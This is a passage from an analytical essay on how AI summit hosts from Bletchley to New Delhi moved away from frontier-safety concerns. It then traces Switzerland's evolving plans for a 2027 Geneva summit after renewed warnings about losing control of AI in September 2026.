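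They work for or with groups that campaign against the power of those companies, and they infer India's motives from its publications without interviewing its officials. But the government's other decisions support their inference. In March 2024 it told companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models, then dropped the demand after industry complained. In later guidelines, it told regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes". The government already preferred light regulation, so it did not need campaigners to persuade it against holding a summit on safety.

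### Did the critics of safety talk win?

Groups concerned with present harms had attacked Bletchley for its focus on existential risk, and the next three hosts each moved away from that focus. The best support for attributing this shift to the critics comes from Bouverot, who said that France had not changed the global conversation about AI and was happy with where it had gone. Critics had been calling Bletchley alarmist since 2023, which probably made it easier for a French official to do the same without seeming reckless.

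The French commission also borrowed some of their concerns. It wanted policy to address concentrated power, disruption at work and the loss of languages and cultures instead of hypothetical catastrophes. Much of that list resembles AI Now's concerns. But the French government meant something different by "concentrated power", because it wanted a French company to become one of the powerful ones.

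The subjects these groups campaigned on mostly did not take safety's place, as we would have expected if the groups had pushed it aside. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate the other camp's defeats, noticed that discussion of current harms in Paris was "notably muted". Macron described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights and trustworthiness, which the EU had put at the centre of its approach since 2020, along with safety. The New Delhi declaration no longer mentioned rights at all.

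The hosts did adopt some vocabulary, but Deshmukh and colleagues show how little a word can commit a government to. Like "democratising" AI, promoting "linguistic diversity" can mean two things: paying for local models, or helping American companies sell theirs in more languages. India's experience with "openness" is a warning. It built a public payments system with an open protocol partly to reduce dependence on large technology companies, but Google Pay and PhonePe, which Walmart owns, now dominate it.

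France went beyond vocabulary in one case, when it put money into Current AI, the foundation for AI in the public interest, but its own commission had proposed such a fund first. Campaigners also wanted measures that would have burdened the hosts or their companies more, such as binding rules or a say for workers over whether employers use AI at all, and the hosts did not offer them.

Vocabulary is still of some use to campaigners, because they can hold a government to its words, but it is much less than a victory over the safety camp. Both camps lost ground to governments that wanted investment, and the critics' arguments were useful to those governments for a while. Safety campaigners who blame the critics would have to explain why France fought the EU's rules on powerful models so hard, when most of the critics wanted more regulation of companies.

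### Geneva after September 2026

Switzerland began with modest and familiar aims. In June 2025 it decided to hold the summit in Geneva. *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), a notice from the country's trade and investment promoter, Switzerland Global Enterprise, says the government wanted to present Switzerland as a centre of research and innovation, and that human rights would be one focus. In New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo (2026). In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a Swiss ambassador, Schneider, promised to build on all four earlier summits, but those summits differed so much that the promise commits Switzerland to very little.

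In one week of July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, gave one message that campaigners against present harms could welcome and another that companies could. On Monday he spoke at the UN Global Dialogue on behalf of about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. He warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation and asked for AI "firmly anchored" in human rights, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a Swiss news agency report. On Wednesday he called for international rules that were as lean as possible, according to the German-language report *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

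The official plan followed in August. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a government press release, sets two priorities under the theme of innovation and trust: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safe use is a very different concern from the dangers discussed at Bletchley, which arise partly from unreleased models. The government put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would not influence the agenda. Outsiders will be able to check that promise roughly by comparing the list of sponsors with the programme.

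Then, within ten days in September, frontier risks returned to the news:

- Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) reported on 14 September that companies themselves were asking for slower development.
- Two days later RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) described staff resigning from major AI companies with warnings about threats to human life. Bengio wanted safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.
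- King Charles warned company heads of existential dangers at a meeting in Scotland. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, adds that nobody there made any commitments.
- A group of 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most powerful systems, as Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, reported for the Swiss site Watson. Critics called the plan a sham solution.
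- Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies admit to catastrophic risks, and asked for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

This was far more high-level attention than any protest at an AI summit had attracted, and it quickly reached the Swiss parliament. On 2 October, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported that members of every parliamentary group wanted global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit. Rösti, who had said in September that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget (*Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, Netzwoche, 2026), now faced an ambitious parliament.

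Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the government had rejected a first motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared part of the concern. Twelve days later, in a *Parldigi direkt* column, the Green member of parliament Andrey (2026) said that the government now supported the cross-party motion and spoke about the summit more boldly in public. These are probably two different motions, since such a quick reversal would be surprising. Andrey is one of the politicians behind the cross-party motion, so he has an interest in saying that it "triggered a lot". But the government's recommendation on a motion is a matter of record, so he had little room to exaggerate its support.

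His goals are much closer to the safety camp's than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. He wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and for banks too important to fail, and independent tests of models that companies now mostly test themselves. Switzerland would also gain a good deal, since Geneva would become the place where governments negotiate rules for critical AI, as Basel is for banking, and a Swiss institute would do the testing. Like Sunak in 2023, the Swiss politicians who want more safety can also see a role in it for their country.

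As of late November the theme had not changed, and Andrey was still proposing "Innovation through Trust" as an improvement. So far the government has changed only its tone and its position on one motion. The September warnings and members of parliament seem to have influenced this more than any campaign group did, though groups may well have briefed those members, which the people who drafted the motion could confirm or deny.

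Events abroad may have the opposite effect. In early October seven European countries endorsed an American declaration that drops the term AI, according to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026). Swiss officials who want both American and Chinese signatures in June will notice which subjects led the United States to refuse to sign in Paris. Parliament's influence is limited because a motion passed by both chambers binds the Swiss government but not the other governments that have to agree on the declaration.
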